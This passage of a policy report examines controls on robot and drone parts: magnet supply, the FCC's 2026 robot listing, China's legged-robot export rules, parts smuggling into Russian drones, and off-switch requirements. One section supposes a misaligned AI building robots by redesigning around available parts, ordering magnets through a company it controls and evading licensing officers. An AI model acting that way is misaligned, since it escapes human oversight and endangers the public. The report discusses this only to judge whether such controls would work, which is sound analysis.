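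$$\frac{170{,}000 \times 1.5}{3} = 85{,}000 \text{ humanoids}.$$

The extremes of the two ranges give about 43,000 and 170,000. A humanoid probably contains more magnet material than a car because it has dozens of motors instead of one or two. Its battery is less than a tenth the size of a car's. Car sales have grown since 2024, so the same percentage would now supply more robots.

Battery controls would not cap the number of humanoids, because humanoids need so few cells. The roughly 50,000 that Counterpoint forecast for 2026 need about 0.15 gigawatt-hours of cells, around one five-thousandth of what electric cars used in 2024. Even if a government halved the supply of cells, at enormous cost to drivers, robot makers could easily outbid car makers for the few they needed.

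Magnets are more promising, but a low cap would still be hard to enforce. If governments allowed 100,000 humanoids a year and wanted to keep cheating below a tenth of that, inspectors would have to notice about 30 tonnes of missing magnets, enough for 10,000 robots. Electric cars use about 25,500 tonnes a year, so inspectors would have to track the car industry's magnets to within about 0.1 per cent, and also watch makers of wind turbines, air conditioners and loudspeakers. High prices would not deter cheating. If magnets cost $70 a kilogram, paying a smuggler ten times as much would add less than $2,000 to the cost of a robot.

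A high cap is easier to enforce. Five million humanoids would need about 15,000 tonnes of magnets, well over half of what the world's electric cars use and perhaps 7 per cent of the output for all purposes. Buying that much in a year would drive up the price and draw complaints from carmakers. Limits on magnets might therefore help prevent an army of millions of robots, but not one of a few thousand, which could be enough for a coup if the robots were armed.

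### China's magnet controls of 2025

China's export controls in 2025 showed how quickly restricting magnets can disrupt manufacturing. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets that contain them, including neodymium magnets with added dysprosium or terbium. Officials could take up to 45 working days to decide on each application. China's magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a car factory in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets.

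That April, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors the controls were affecting Optimus, whose arms need especially compact motors. He said China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used in weapons, and that Tesla was seeking a licence. Tesla built far fewer robots that year than the several thousand it had aimed for, but press reports attributed much of the shortfall to problems with the robots' hands, so the controls account for only part of it.

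Exports recovered over the summer as officials issued more licences. In October China announced much wider controls, which would have covered some foreign-made goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. It suspended them the next month under a trade truce.

China's export controls on magnets never restricted sales inside China, where AGIBOT and Unitree build their robots. An export limit moves robot production to the country that imposes it, and reduces the world total only if factories there do not make up the difference. The controls also led other governments to pay for magnet factories of their own. If MP Materials reaches 10,000 tonnes a year, it would make enough magnets for more than 3 million humanoids, so a country that uses its control of the magnet supply may not keep it for long.

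By July 2026, the argument for restricting Chinese robots had come to include the need for a domestic supply of parts. That month, Robbins (2026) testified to a House subcommittee on behalf of AUVSI, a trade association for makers of drones and robots. He supported a bill against robots from foreign adversaries but wanted Congress to pair it with investment in rare-earth magnets and other critical parts.

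### The American listing of 28 July 2026

Six days after that hearing, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications in the United States, restricted foreign robots without waiting for Congress. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the country. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List, a register of products that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, cannot get this authorisation. The FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list. By law it cannot add products on its own initiative, so it acted on a determination that a group of agencies convened by the White House had sent the day before.

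An advanced robotic device is a mobile machine that meets four conditions, which Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) sets out:

1. It can move over the ground.
2. It operates at a distance from a human operator, following commands, sensor data or both.
3. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
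4. It contains a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as its movement or data collection. The software may run on a distant server.

The definition covers humanoids, robot dogs, robot vacuum cleaners and robot lawnmowers. In August the FCC added that it may also cover automated guided vehicles, the carts that follow fixed routes around warehouses, according to Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). The definition excludes cars, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, many medical devices and fixed industrial arms. Drones have had their own entry on the list since December 2025.

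The listing applies to new models. According to an FCC (2026) fact sheet, shops may keep importing and selling models the commission had already authorised, owners may keep using their robots, and the listing does not affect federal government purchases. Until at least January 2029, makers may also send those older models software updates that fix flaws or keep the robots working.

Changing the hardware of an authorised model requires a waiver. The FCC granted the first such waiver in October, as the law firm Wiley reports in *Covered List Roundup*. That same week, the FCC gave Intel a one-year waiver to avoid disrupting American chip production, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026).

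A foreign maker with a new model can ask the Department of War for conditional approval. By 1 January 2028 it must submit a list of every component with its country of origin, the names of anyone who owns 5 per cent or more of the company, and a dated plan for manufacturing in the United States. The first approval for robots went to four lawnmower platforms from the Swedish company Husqvarna (Davis, 2026, *FCC Grants First Robotics Ban Exemption to a Robomower Company*).

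Chinese companies have little hope of approval. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) warns that an applicant that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers is very unlikely to succeed, whatever it promises to build in America.

### What counts as an American robot

A robot is exempt from the listing if it is a "domestic end product" under the government's purchasing rules. It must be manufactured in the United States, and American components must make up more than a set share of the cost of all its components. The purchasing rule, *25.101 General*, currently sets that share at 65 per cent, for items delivered from 2024 through 2028, and raises it to 75 per cent from 2029. Nikkei Asia gives the same figures for 2028 and 2029, but K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) incorrectly gives 70 per cent for 2029.

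For a robot with $20,000 of components, the foreign ones must cost less than $7,000 now and less than $5,000 from 2029. Gavekal estimates that the actuators alone cost between $8,000 and $12,000, so a humanoid with foreign actuators will fail the test even if every other part is American. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that parts from allies also count as foreign, so Japanese gears count toward the limit just as Chinese ones do.

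The test has two weaknesses. Under American purchasing law, only components that go directly into the finished product normally count, so an actuator that an American supplier assembles from Chinese magnets and gears can count as American. Sidley notes that the listing doesn't restrict actuators or batteries sold on their own, so it doesn't stop that supplier from importing more.

The other weakness is in how the listing treats commercially available off-the-shelf products. The purchasing rule waives the content test when the government buys such products, and both Morgan Lewis and Morrison Foerster interpret the waiver as also applying to the listing. If they are right, a company could assemble an ordinary commercial robot in Texas almost entirely from Chinese parts and sell it freely. But K&L Gates and Nikkei Asia both describe the FCC's published guidance as requiring more than 65 per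 cent American content, and neither mentions such an exception. A manufacturer would be unwise to build a factory that depends on the waiver before the FCC settles the matter.

A separate FCC rule has restricted some individual parts since 13 October. It bars devices that contain chips or similar "logic-bearing" components from a company on the Covered List, if that company couldn't get authorisation for the finished device itself. Wiley reports that the FCC has already used the rule against two products with chips from a Huawei subsidiary. Unitree and AGIBOT were not on the list the FCC published in July, so the rule does not generally cover their motors or controllers.

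### China's Announcement No. 63

On 30 November 2026, China announced its own controls on robots, which work in the opposite direction. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence to sell certain legged robots, joints, software and know-how abroad. The full text is in China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026). A robot needs a licence if it reaches any one of these thresholds:

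| Feature | Robot with feet | Robot with wheels on its legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery, at rated load | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Weight without battery, at rated load | 65 kg | 65 kg |
| Works reliably in heat or cold | 55°C or hotter, or −30°C or colder | The same |
| Communications | Radio set or satellite link | The same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Length of jump | 60 cm | 100 cm |
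| Height it can climb | 30 cm | 80 cm |

An ordinary stair is less than 20 centimetres high, so the climbing threshold for robots with feet is well above what a robot needs indoors. Unitree's industrial robot dog, the B2, would need a licence because of its speed alone, which the company advertises as more than 6 metres per second, or about 22 kilometres an hour.

Reports conflict on whether these thresholds apply to humanoids. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots, robot joints* (2026) treats small humanoids as exempt because they are under the weight limit, which implies that heavy ones need a licence, but the site acknowledges it had not seen the full list. Stan's *China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December* (2026) and TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026)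 report that the hardware rule excludes two-legged robots.

A note under the thresholds in the ministry's text excludes robots with one or two feet, whatever their weight or speed, unless they can be joined into a robot that the rule controls. An ordinary two-legged humanoid is therefore exempt. A humanoid torso on a wheeled base has no legs, so it is outside the definition of a legged robot.

The joint rule covers integrated units that combine a motor, gearing, a position sensor and drive electronics. A unit needs a licence if its maximum torque is above 200 newton-metres and above 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its weight. A torque of 200 newton-metres would hold up about 20 kilograms at the end of a one-metre arm, and a joint just above that torque would need a licence only if it weighed less than about 2 kilograms.

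But the rule applies only to joints specially designed for the controlled robots. Unitree advertises torque of up to 360 newton-metres, and 189 newton-metres per kilogram, for the joints of its H1 humanoid. Both figures are far above the limits, yet a joint designed only for the H1 is exempt because the H1 has two legs. A supplier that sells the same joint for both humanoids and large robot dogs will find it harder to decide what to declare.

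The controls on software are much stricter. They cover operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to cloud servers, and systems for collecting data and training models, if they are specially designed for legged robots of any type, including humanoids. The ten controlled technologies include dexterous hands, navigation, motion control and the coordination of many robots at once, but motion control used in basic research is exempt.

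The announcement does not specify whether the software rule covers the operating system inside an exempt humanoid. If officials treat the system as controlled software, Unitree could export an H1 body without a licence but not the program that makes it walk. If they treat it as part of the robot, the rule mainly affects companies that sell development tools or share designs with foreign partners. Stan reports that Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2 per cent after the announcement, so some investors evidently feared the stricter reading or expected more controls.

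Exporters of robots that come close to a threshold must state their exact specifications on the customs form, and officials can hold a shipment while they check.

### Whether the rules serve their stated aims

The American determination bases the listing on dependence on foreign suppliers and the risk that outsiders could spy through robots or take control of them. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026) reports that bringing manufacturing back is another stated goal.

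The listing will probably improve security, but slowly. It keeps out new foreign models, although Chinese robots that are already authorised can stay on sale indefinitely, and their makers can still reach them through updates. Blocking the updates would leave known flaws unpatched, so the FCC had no good option for robots already in use. The listing is also based on where a robot is built, not how well it is protected, so a well-protected Japanese robot needs the Pentagon's permission and a carelessly programmed American one does not. Federal agencies can still buy the same machines, which is odd for a security measure, but Morgan Lewis notes that other purchasing rules may restrict these purchases.

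The listing creates demand for American products but does nothing to increase their supply. Peter Cowhey, a former FCC official, told Nikkei Asia that there was "no particular mechanism" for getting from Chinese products to American ones. Some American companies are pleased with the listing, and the chief executive of Standard Bots, which makes industrial robots, wants the FCC to restrict fixed robot arms as well.

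Researchers may suffer most. A trade association found that 28 of the 31 papers it examined on humanoids or robot dogs led by American universities used Unitree robots. K&L Gates reports that the FCC has also proposed cutting the number of foreign robots that can be imported for research and development from 4,000 to 40. Making it harder for researchers to get robots is counterproductive if the United States wants its own robot industry, because they are the people who will found it.

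China's stated aims are national security and non-proliferation. A ministry spokesperson said the controlled items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). An army would want a robot that meets the thresholds for heat, cold, range and radio. But a buyer could fit a radio to an exempt robot dog after it arrives, and a lighter, slower one can still carry a camera or a small explosive. The exemption for two-legged robots makes some military sense, because today's humanoids are slow and fall over on rough ground, but it also leaves China's most celebrated export uncontrolled.

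The military explanation fits the software and technology rules less well, because they apply equally to a humanoid that serves coffee and a robot dog that scouts for infantry. The rules make more sense as a way to keep Chinese know-how from foreign competitors or as bargaining leverage, though the ministry has promised to approve applications that meet its requirements. How many licences it refuses, and to whom, will show how it intends to use the rules.

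### Whether they would slow a misaligned AI

Neither government designed its rule to stop a misaligned AI from building robots, so it would be unfair to call either rule a failure for not doing so. But people who worry about that danger may mistakenly count the rules as progress against it.

Neither rule limits how many robots anyone may build. The FCC authorises models without capping quantities, so a company could import a million copies of a robot approved in 2025, or build any number of robots that pass the American content test. China's rule applies only to exports, so an AI that directed a Chinese factory to build robots for use in China would not need a licence under Announcement No. 63. An AI that exported two-legged robots would not need one either, unless officials decided that the software inside them required it.

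The rules could still cause delay by making parts scarce or expensive. The length of the delay depends on how fast the industry is growing. If output multiplies by $g$ each year and a control divides it by $c$, growth at the same rate makes up the loss in

$$\frac{\ln c}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

Counterpoint's forecast for 2026 was about three times the 2025 figure, so $g$ is about 3. At that rate, a control that halved output would delay the industry by about seven and a half months, and one that cut output by 90 per cent would delay it by about two years. Growth will not stay at that rate forever, and a control that also lowered the growth rate would cause a longer delay. But seven months is a small gain for a measure that might cost an industry half its sales, and the measure would be worthwhile only if people used the time to make AI safer.

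A capable AI could also get around the controls in ways that ordinary manufacturers can't. It could redesign a robot around whatever parts were available, and it could use one standard design, whereas today's companies each order their own. It might order magnets through a car company that it advised or controlled. None of this would require breaking into anything, because a licensing officer reading an application can't easily tell that an AI chose the supplier.

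In the longer run, both rules may make a robot buildout harder to stop. An AI that controlled American robot factories today would still depend on Chinese magnets, batteries and motor controllers, and China could cut it off within weeks, as Ford found. China would lose that power once the United States had its own magnet and actuator factories. China's controls on software give other countries a similar reason to develop their own software. Two complete supply chains are safer for each country in a trade war, but no single supplier could then stop a runaway robot industry by refusing to sell to it.

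The paperwork may be more useful against this danger than the prohibitions. An applicant for conditional approval has to show American officials where each component comes from and how concentrated its supply is. Exporters of many Chinese robots and joints will have to declare detailed specifications to customs. If officials in both countries compared these records with what companies had announced, they might notice someone buying joints for half a million robots that no customer had ordered. Neither rule currently sets a number of robots at which an official has to ask what they are for.

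## What parts controls have done to military drones

The rules on robot parts are too recent to judge, but governments have restricted military drone parts for years. The war in Ukraine is the best available test of whether such restrictions limit weapons. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, a coalition of 39 countries has tried to keep advanced technology out of Russian weapons, according to IISS's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025). China, which makes most of the world's small drones and their parts, began requiring export licences for some of them in 2023. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both have far more drones now than they had in 2023.

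### What investigators found in Russian drones

Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, takes apart captured and crashed Russian weapons and lists the foreign parts in an online database. On 2 March 2026 the database listed 5,534 parts from 190 weapons, according to DroneXL (2026). According to Kohanets in *Chinese Components Dominate Russian Drones Used Against Ukraine, Says Intelligence Report*, HUR estimated that 60 to 65 per cent of the parts in drones recovered in May 2025 were Chinese. American and Swiss parts came next.

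HUR wants tighter sanctions and chooses what to publish, so outside checks are useful. In July 2023, Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, examined the remains of two Geran-2 drones, which is too small a sample to confirm HUR's percentages. The Geran-2 is Russia's version of the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone that flies to a target and explodes.

The Jetson, a computer smaller than a credit card that Nvidia sells for robots and cameras, is the part that matters most for autonomous weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* identifies one in the Lancet-3, which uses it to find and follow objects by itself. HUR found a newer Jetson in the V2U, a drone that probably navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA,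 Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. TechSpot reports another in the MS001, a variant of the Shahed. In August 2026 HUR announced finding one in a new missile, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). These finds don't show how many Jetsons Russia has.

Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, and the version of its Jetson computer found in a Russian S-71M missile came out in 2023, so someone else must have supplied it. According to OODA Loop's *Ukraine Says Nvidia Jetson Gear Found in Russian S-71M Missile*, Nvidia told reporters that resellers offer used Jetsons and that it cannot track its products after sale. TechSpot describes smugglers relabelling Nvidia hardware as consumer gadgets and sending it in small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore and Turkey. American investigators estimated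 that about $17 million worth reached Russia in 2023. If it were all Jetsons at about $600 each, that would be some 28,000 units, which would take up less than a cubic metre without their packaging.

Russia's Chinese suppliers also disguise their goods. For Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026), a journalist posing as a Russian military contractor ordered satellite-navigation antennas from the Chinese company Harxon. Harxon exports them as farm equipment because China forbids selling them to military users, and it arranged this sale through a shell company, NavX. Antennas from the two companies make up most of the satellite-navigation systems found in the wreckage of Geran drones.

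Smuggling parts doesn't seem to take long. In spring 2026 Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said that Russian drones used in the previous week's attacks contained German, Japanese, Swiss, American, Taiwanese and British parts made in 2025 (Ukrainska Pravda's *New foreign-made components discovered in Russian drones* (2026)). The parts therefore reached the battlefield within about 16 months of being made, including the time taken to build the drones.

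### How China's limits grew

The first restriction came from DJI, the largest maker of small drones, which suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. Ukrainian units turned to resellers, and the price of a popular model rose from about $2,600 to $2,900, according to *Building the Arsenal*, the Snake Island Institute's study of Ukraine's drone suppliers.

In September 2023, the Chinese government began requiring export licences for certain drones and for parts that included engines, thermal cameras and radio equipment. Within weeks, Russian sellers of farm and industrial drones had run out of stock or doubled their prices, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Hit by China's Drone Export Curbs* (2023).

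Accounts differ on the next round, in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that the ministry added infrared equipment, targeting lasers and precise motion sensors while lifting temporary limits on some civilian drones. The Snake Island Institute and CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power* describe a much wider cut-off that also covered motors, frames and flight controllers, the small computers that keep a drone level. Exporters and customs officers may have blocked more than the published list required. The institute says motors and cameras became harder to send by parcel post.

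The limits on batteries have been narrower. In October 2025 China announced that it would require export licences for lithium-ion batteries that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram (Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies*). Small attack drones usually carry cells below that threshold.

China's latest drone export rules took effect on 18 November 2026. According to *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), a drone that can fly for three hours or more beyond the operator's sight needs a licence. One that flies for between 30 minutes and three hours, and can cope with gusts of 46 kilometres an hour, goes through a simpler procedure. A small attack drone with 25 minutes of flight is below both limits.

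The rules also cover aircraft engines above 16 kilowatts and autopilots designed for drones. A Shahed's engine produces about 37 kilowatts. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) adds that certain electric motors and speed controllers, which feed current to the motors, now need licences. Vlasiuk thanked China but said that some critical parts were still uncontrolled. Drone engines had needed licences since 2023, yet Chinese companies had shipped some to Russia as "cooling units". The new rules will therefore make little difference to Shaheds unless customs officers inspect more shipments.

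### Prices and delays

In 2025 the Snake Island Institute and an industry council questioned 30 Ukrainian manufacturers. Twelve reported delays from China, and 11 complained about the cost of components. One company said that deliveries from China were hardly late, but that others had told it they were waiting behind large Russian orders. The sample is small, and the council represents companies that would gain from more state support.

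By early 2024, when Chinese flight controllers were hard to get, some components cost Ukrainian drone makers three times as much as before. A Turkish company's quote for air freight rose from $2,000 to $3,500 in a month, and thermal-camera parts more than doubled in price, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Drone Parts Prices Double*. In the United States, high-end thermal modules rose from $400–500 to more than $1,500, partly because of new American tariffs on Chinese goods.

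Buyers can get round the rules by purchasing parts through a third country. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian company Vyriy Drone, estimates that this adds only 1 to 2 per cent to the cost and considers the delay a bigger problem.

Russian buyers went further and bought a Chinese motor plant and production lines, according to Ukrainian businessmen. The founder of another Ukrainian company, TAF Drones, was negotiating for the whole output of the plant, about 100,000 motors a month, when Russians bought it. A different Chinese supplier told Babenko that he could now order motors with almost no wait, because its big Russian customer had moved production lines it had bought to Russia and no longer needed to order. If these accounts are right, export licences no longer affect those motors.

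### How Ukraine replaced Chinese parts

China supplied nearly 90 per cent of Ukraine's imported drone parts by value in early 2024 and about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025. The actual drop is probably smaller, because most of the rest came from the European Union, and some of that may be Chinese goods that European intermediaries resold. The customs figures are also incomplete. They show $135 million of imported parts in 2024, when Ukraine made 2.2 million drones, which works out to about $62 a drone, too little even for a cheap one.

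Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues estimated how much of each part Ukraine makes for itself, using interviews from late 2025 and manufacturers' own figures.

| Part | Ukrainian share | Possible share within a year | What still comes mainly from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | 85% | 100% | Carbon fibre |
| Control radio | 70% | 100% | Up to half of the components |
| Flight and speed controllers | 25% | 75% | Circuit boards |
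| Thermal camera | 14% | 90% | Sensors and lenses in the cheaper models |
| Motor | 12% | 50% | Magnets and bearings |

The forecasts are probably optimistic, since they assume that customers will appear. Drone makers mostly buy on price, and Ukrainian component makers cannot cut prices until they get large orders. A Ukrainian motor costs about $150 and a Chinese one about $70, according to another DroneXL (2026) article. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, so an extra $80 for one motor on each would add up to roughly $260 million a year. That is a lot for a small manufacturer but less than 1 per cent of the 30 billion euros that Ukraine set aside for drones in 2026.

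In June 2026, some Ukrainian companies still got up to 40 per cent of their components from China (RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's arms makers reveal the defense sector's most critical shortage* (2026)).

### Output before and after

| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | Manufacturers | New Chinese limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 | 7 | None by the government |
| 2023 | 800,000 | 87 | Engines, thermal cameras, radios |
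| 2024 | 2.2 million | More than 500 | Sensors and lasers; perhaps motors and controllers |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | | High-energy batteries |

Ukraine's drone output grew after every round of limits, but demand and state support were growing too, so this doesn't prove that the limits had no effect. In mid-2023, shortly before the first Chinese licences took effect, Ukraine stopped charging value added tax and customs duty on imported drone components. Recorded imports of parts rose from $3.2 million in the first half of that year to $14.4 million in the second, and the effect of the licences, if any, can't be separated from the effects of the tax cut and the army's orders.

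Ukrainian manufacturers said they could make up to 10 million drones a year if somebody ordered them, which is the best evidence about what limited production. They have an interest in overstating their capacity, but if they could make even half that many, a shortage of money limited output in 2025 more than a shortage of parts did.

Ukraine's tax exemption also slowed the replacement of Chinese parts, because it covers finished Chinese motors but not the magnets that Ukrainian factories need to make their own. Some of the dependence that people attribute to Chinese dominance therefore results from Ukrainian tax law.

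Russia received its first Shaheds from Iran in August 2022 and was making its own versions by the following year, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. The Kyiv Independent reported that more than 32,000 Russian-made Shaheds struck Ukraine in 2025. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted 5,131 launches that December, including decoys. That was the lowest monthly figure since the start of autumn, but it isn't evidence of a parts shortage, because launches also depend on weather, stocks and tactics.

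Neither side's production total shows how many drones it would have built without the controls. The controls clearly changed where parts came from, and they made some parts slower to arrive and more expensive. If they also reduced the number of drones built, the reduction was small compared with the growth from war spending.

### The American restrictions

The United States, by contrast, has restricted drones to stop depending on Chinese ones. On 22 December 2025 the FCC added new models of foreign-made drones to its Covered List, seven months before it did the same for robots. The entry also covers foreign-made critical components, including flight controllers, radios, cameras, batteries and motors. As with robots, models that the FCC had already authorised could stay on sale.

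Within weeks, in January 2026, the FCC granted an exemption until the start of 2027 to drones and components on the Pentagon's Blue List of approved products. It also exempted drones and components with enough American content to count as domestic under federal purchasing rules.

The limits on components have a large gap, because FCC authorisation mainly concerns devices that emit radio signals, and a plain motor or battery pack generally never needed it. *The FCC Didn't Catch Everything*, a blog post by chinatechbite, points out that adding such a part to the FCC's list does not create a new requirement. On that reading, an American company can still build drones around imported Chinese motors.

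China's own export controls may restrict the supply of drone parts to American makers. In June 2026 China put ten American companies on its export control list, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal and the motor maker Aveox, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Since 5 August it has reviewed every export of controlled drone parts to the United States case by case (Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026)). DroneLife expects longer waits for parts, since many American makers still buy motors, batteries and cameras from China.

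Skydio's experience suggests that these parts are hard to replace. RFE/RL reports that the company had spent years building a supply chain outside China when Beijing sanctioned it in October 2024, after it won a contract from Taiwan. Skydio still depended on China for some parts, and the sanctions left it with a backlog of orders.

*Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, found that some non-Chinese components cost up to ten times as much as Chinese ones. In mid-2025 three leading American makers together could produce about 48,000 small drones a year, as many as Ukraine made every four or five days. The US Army's 2026 budget priced a set of six small attack drones, with a controller and goggles, at $34,846, or about $5,800 a drone, while some of Ukraine's cost a few hundred dollars. American companies can evidently build drones without Chinese parts, but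 not yet in the numbers or at the prices seen in the war in Ukraine.

### Which parts a government can control

The effect of controlling a part depends more on whether a drone can do without it than on how many companies make it. Nearly every small attack drone uses the AT7456E, a chip made only in China, to display speed and battery level on the pilot's video. Controlling that chip would be a nuisance but would not ground the drones, because designers could use a more expensive video processor or the pilot could fly without the display. Magnets are a better choke point because a light, powerful motor needs them and Ukraine cannot make them at scale.

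**Civilian demand** hides a drone programme's magnets even better than a humanoid factory's. If each of a drone's four motors contains 5 grams of magnet, which is a rough guess, 7 million drones need

$$7{,}000{,}000 \times 4 \times 5 \text{ grams} = 140 \text{ tonnes}.$$

That is about half of 1 per cent of what the world's electric cars use in a year.

The Shahed's engine is, in principle, one of the easiest drone parts to control. Each drone needs one large engine that has few civilian uses, and a year's attacks take tens of thousands of them, too large to post in small parcels. But size helps inspectors only if they look inside the box, and engines falsely labeled "cooling units" still got past the controls. This suggests that the weak point was enforcement rather than the choice of part.

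**Traceability** is poor for almost everything in a drone. HUR can often read a maker's name and date on a chip, but these identify the factory, not the reseller who sent the chip to Russia. Nvidia can no longer track a Jetson once it is sold. An expiring licence in the module would help, but it would also wrongly stop Jetsons that honest owners run without an internet connection.

Parts controls become less effective as buyers develop substitutes. Ukraine went from importing most of its drone airframes to making 85 per cent of them in about three years, but it still makes only 12 per cent of its motors. A control on a simple part may therefore remain effective for only a year or two. One on magnets or thermal sensors could last much longer, because replacing them requires mines, refineries or specialised factories. Announcing limits gradually, as China has done, gives everyone time to stockpile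 parts and build their own production.

### The case for controls that leak

A control can be worthwhile even if determined buyers get round it. An army has a limited budget, so higher costs mean fewer weapons. Suppose smuggling and substitution made each Shahed 20 per cent more expensive and Russia's spending on them stayed the same. It could then afford

$$\frac{32{,}000}{1.2} \approx 26{,}700$$

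instead of 32,000. That is about 5,300 fewer drones a year, each with 50 to 90 kilograms of explosives. The 20 per cent is invented, but several of the price rises in this war were much larger.

Delaying drone production can also be useful. A few months hardly matter over a decade, but they can determine whether drones arrive before or after an offensive. Ukraine's drone output grew about 1.8-fold from 2024 to 2025. At that rate, losing a fifth of output is equivalent to a delay of about four and a half months.

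This argument works only if the control hurts the attacker more than the defender. China's limits formally applied to both Russia and Ukraine, but Russia could buy whole factories and has grown closer to China. Ukraine had to queue and pay intermediaries. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026) reports that it also had to obtain an EU exemption to buy Chinese components. A control can weaken the defender if a neutral country enforces it more strictly against the defender than against the attacker.

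As with magnets for robots, every shortage of drone parts gives buyers a reason to build their own factories. So a government that may later need to stop a much more dangerous build-up might do better to save its strongest restriction until then.

Controls that smugglers can partly evade are easier to justify for the computers that let a drone choose its own target than for drones in general. If an army makes a million drones a year and can smuggle in only 28,000 Jetson computers, fewer than 3 per cent of its drones can carry one. The rest need a pilot, or a weaker computer that can follow a target only after a person has selected it. Such a control would barely change the number of drones, but it could keep most of them from becoming autonomous weapons, at least until cheaper chips could do the same job.

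## Requiring the switch by law and checking that machines have it

Manufacturers may leave out an off switch, so governments can require one by law. Several governments have promised to be able to deactivate their own autonomous weapons, but few of these promises are binding.

| Rule | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Clear procedures for operators to deactivate a weapon | American forces, until the Pentagon changes it |
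| Pentagon AI principles (2020) | The ability to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system | The same |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Safeguards, for example deactivation | Nobody |
| UN draft on autonomous weapons (December 2025) | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism that ends the weapon's activity by itself | Nobody |
| EU Machinery Regulation (2023) | Emergency stops, and remote stops for some autonomous machines | Anyone who sells machinery in the EU, from January 2027 |
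| China's humanoid ethics standard (December 2026 draft) | A tamper-proof identity for each robot | Nobody yet |

### What the United States and its partners have promised

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that operators have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator what to do. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

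The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles come closer to requiring an off switch. One of them calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Neither document specifies how quickly the system must stop, how often the switch may fail, or whether it must work when an enemy is jamming the link.

Both are internal policies, which the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress. It only has to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that rejected "utopian idealism" in the department's approach to responsible AI. The directive was still in force a few weeks later, when OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon cited it.

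The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, extends the same idea to other countries. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states agree that they should have safeguards against failures, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors.

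### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that produced the binding limits on mines that fail to switch themselves off. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible elements of an agreement. Under the group's December 2025 draft (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025), states "should" ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. A weapon with only a timer and no radio would satisfy this, as would one with only a stop command. Unlike the mine rules, the draft sets no limit on the failure rate.

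The group held its last meeting from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The draft under discussion still included the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon, and Human Rights Watch's statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged states to keep it. The Red Cross wanted to keep the whole paragraph on human judgement and control, along with a requirement to test weapons in realistic and varied conditions (ICRC, *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026).

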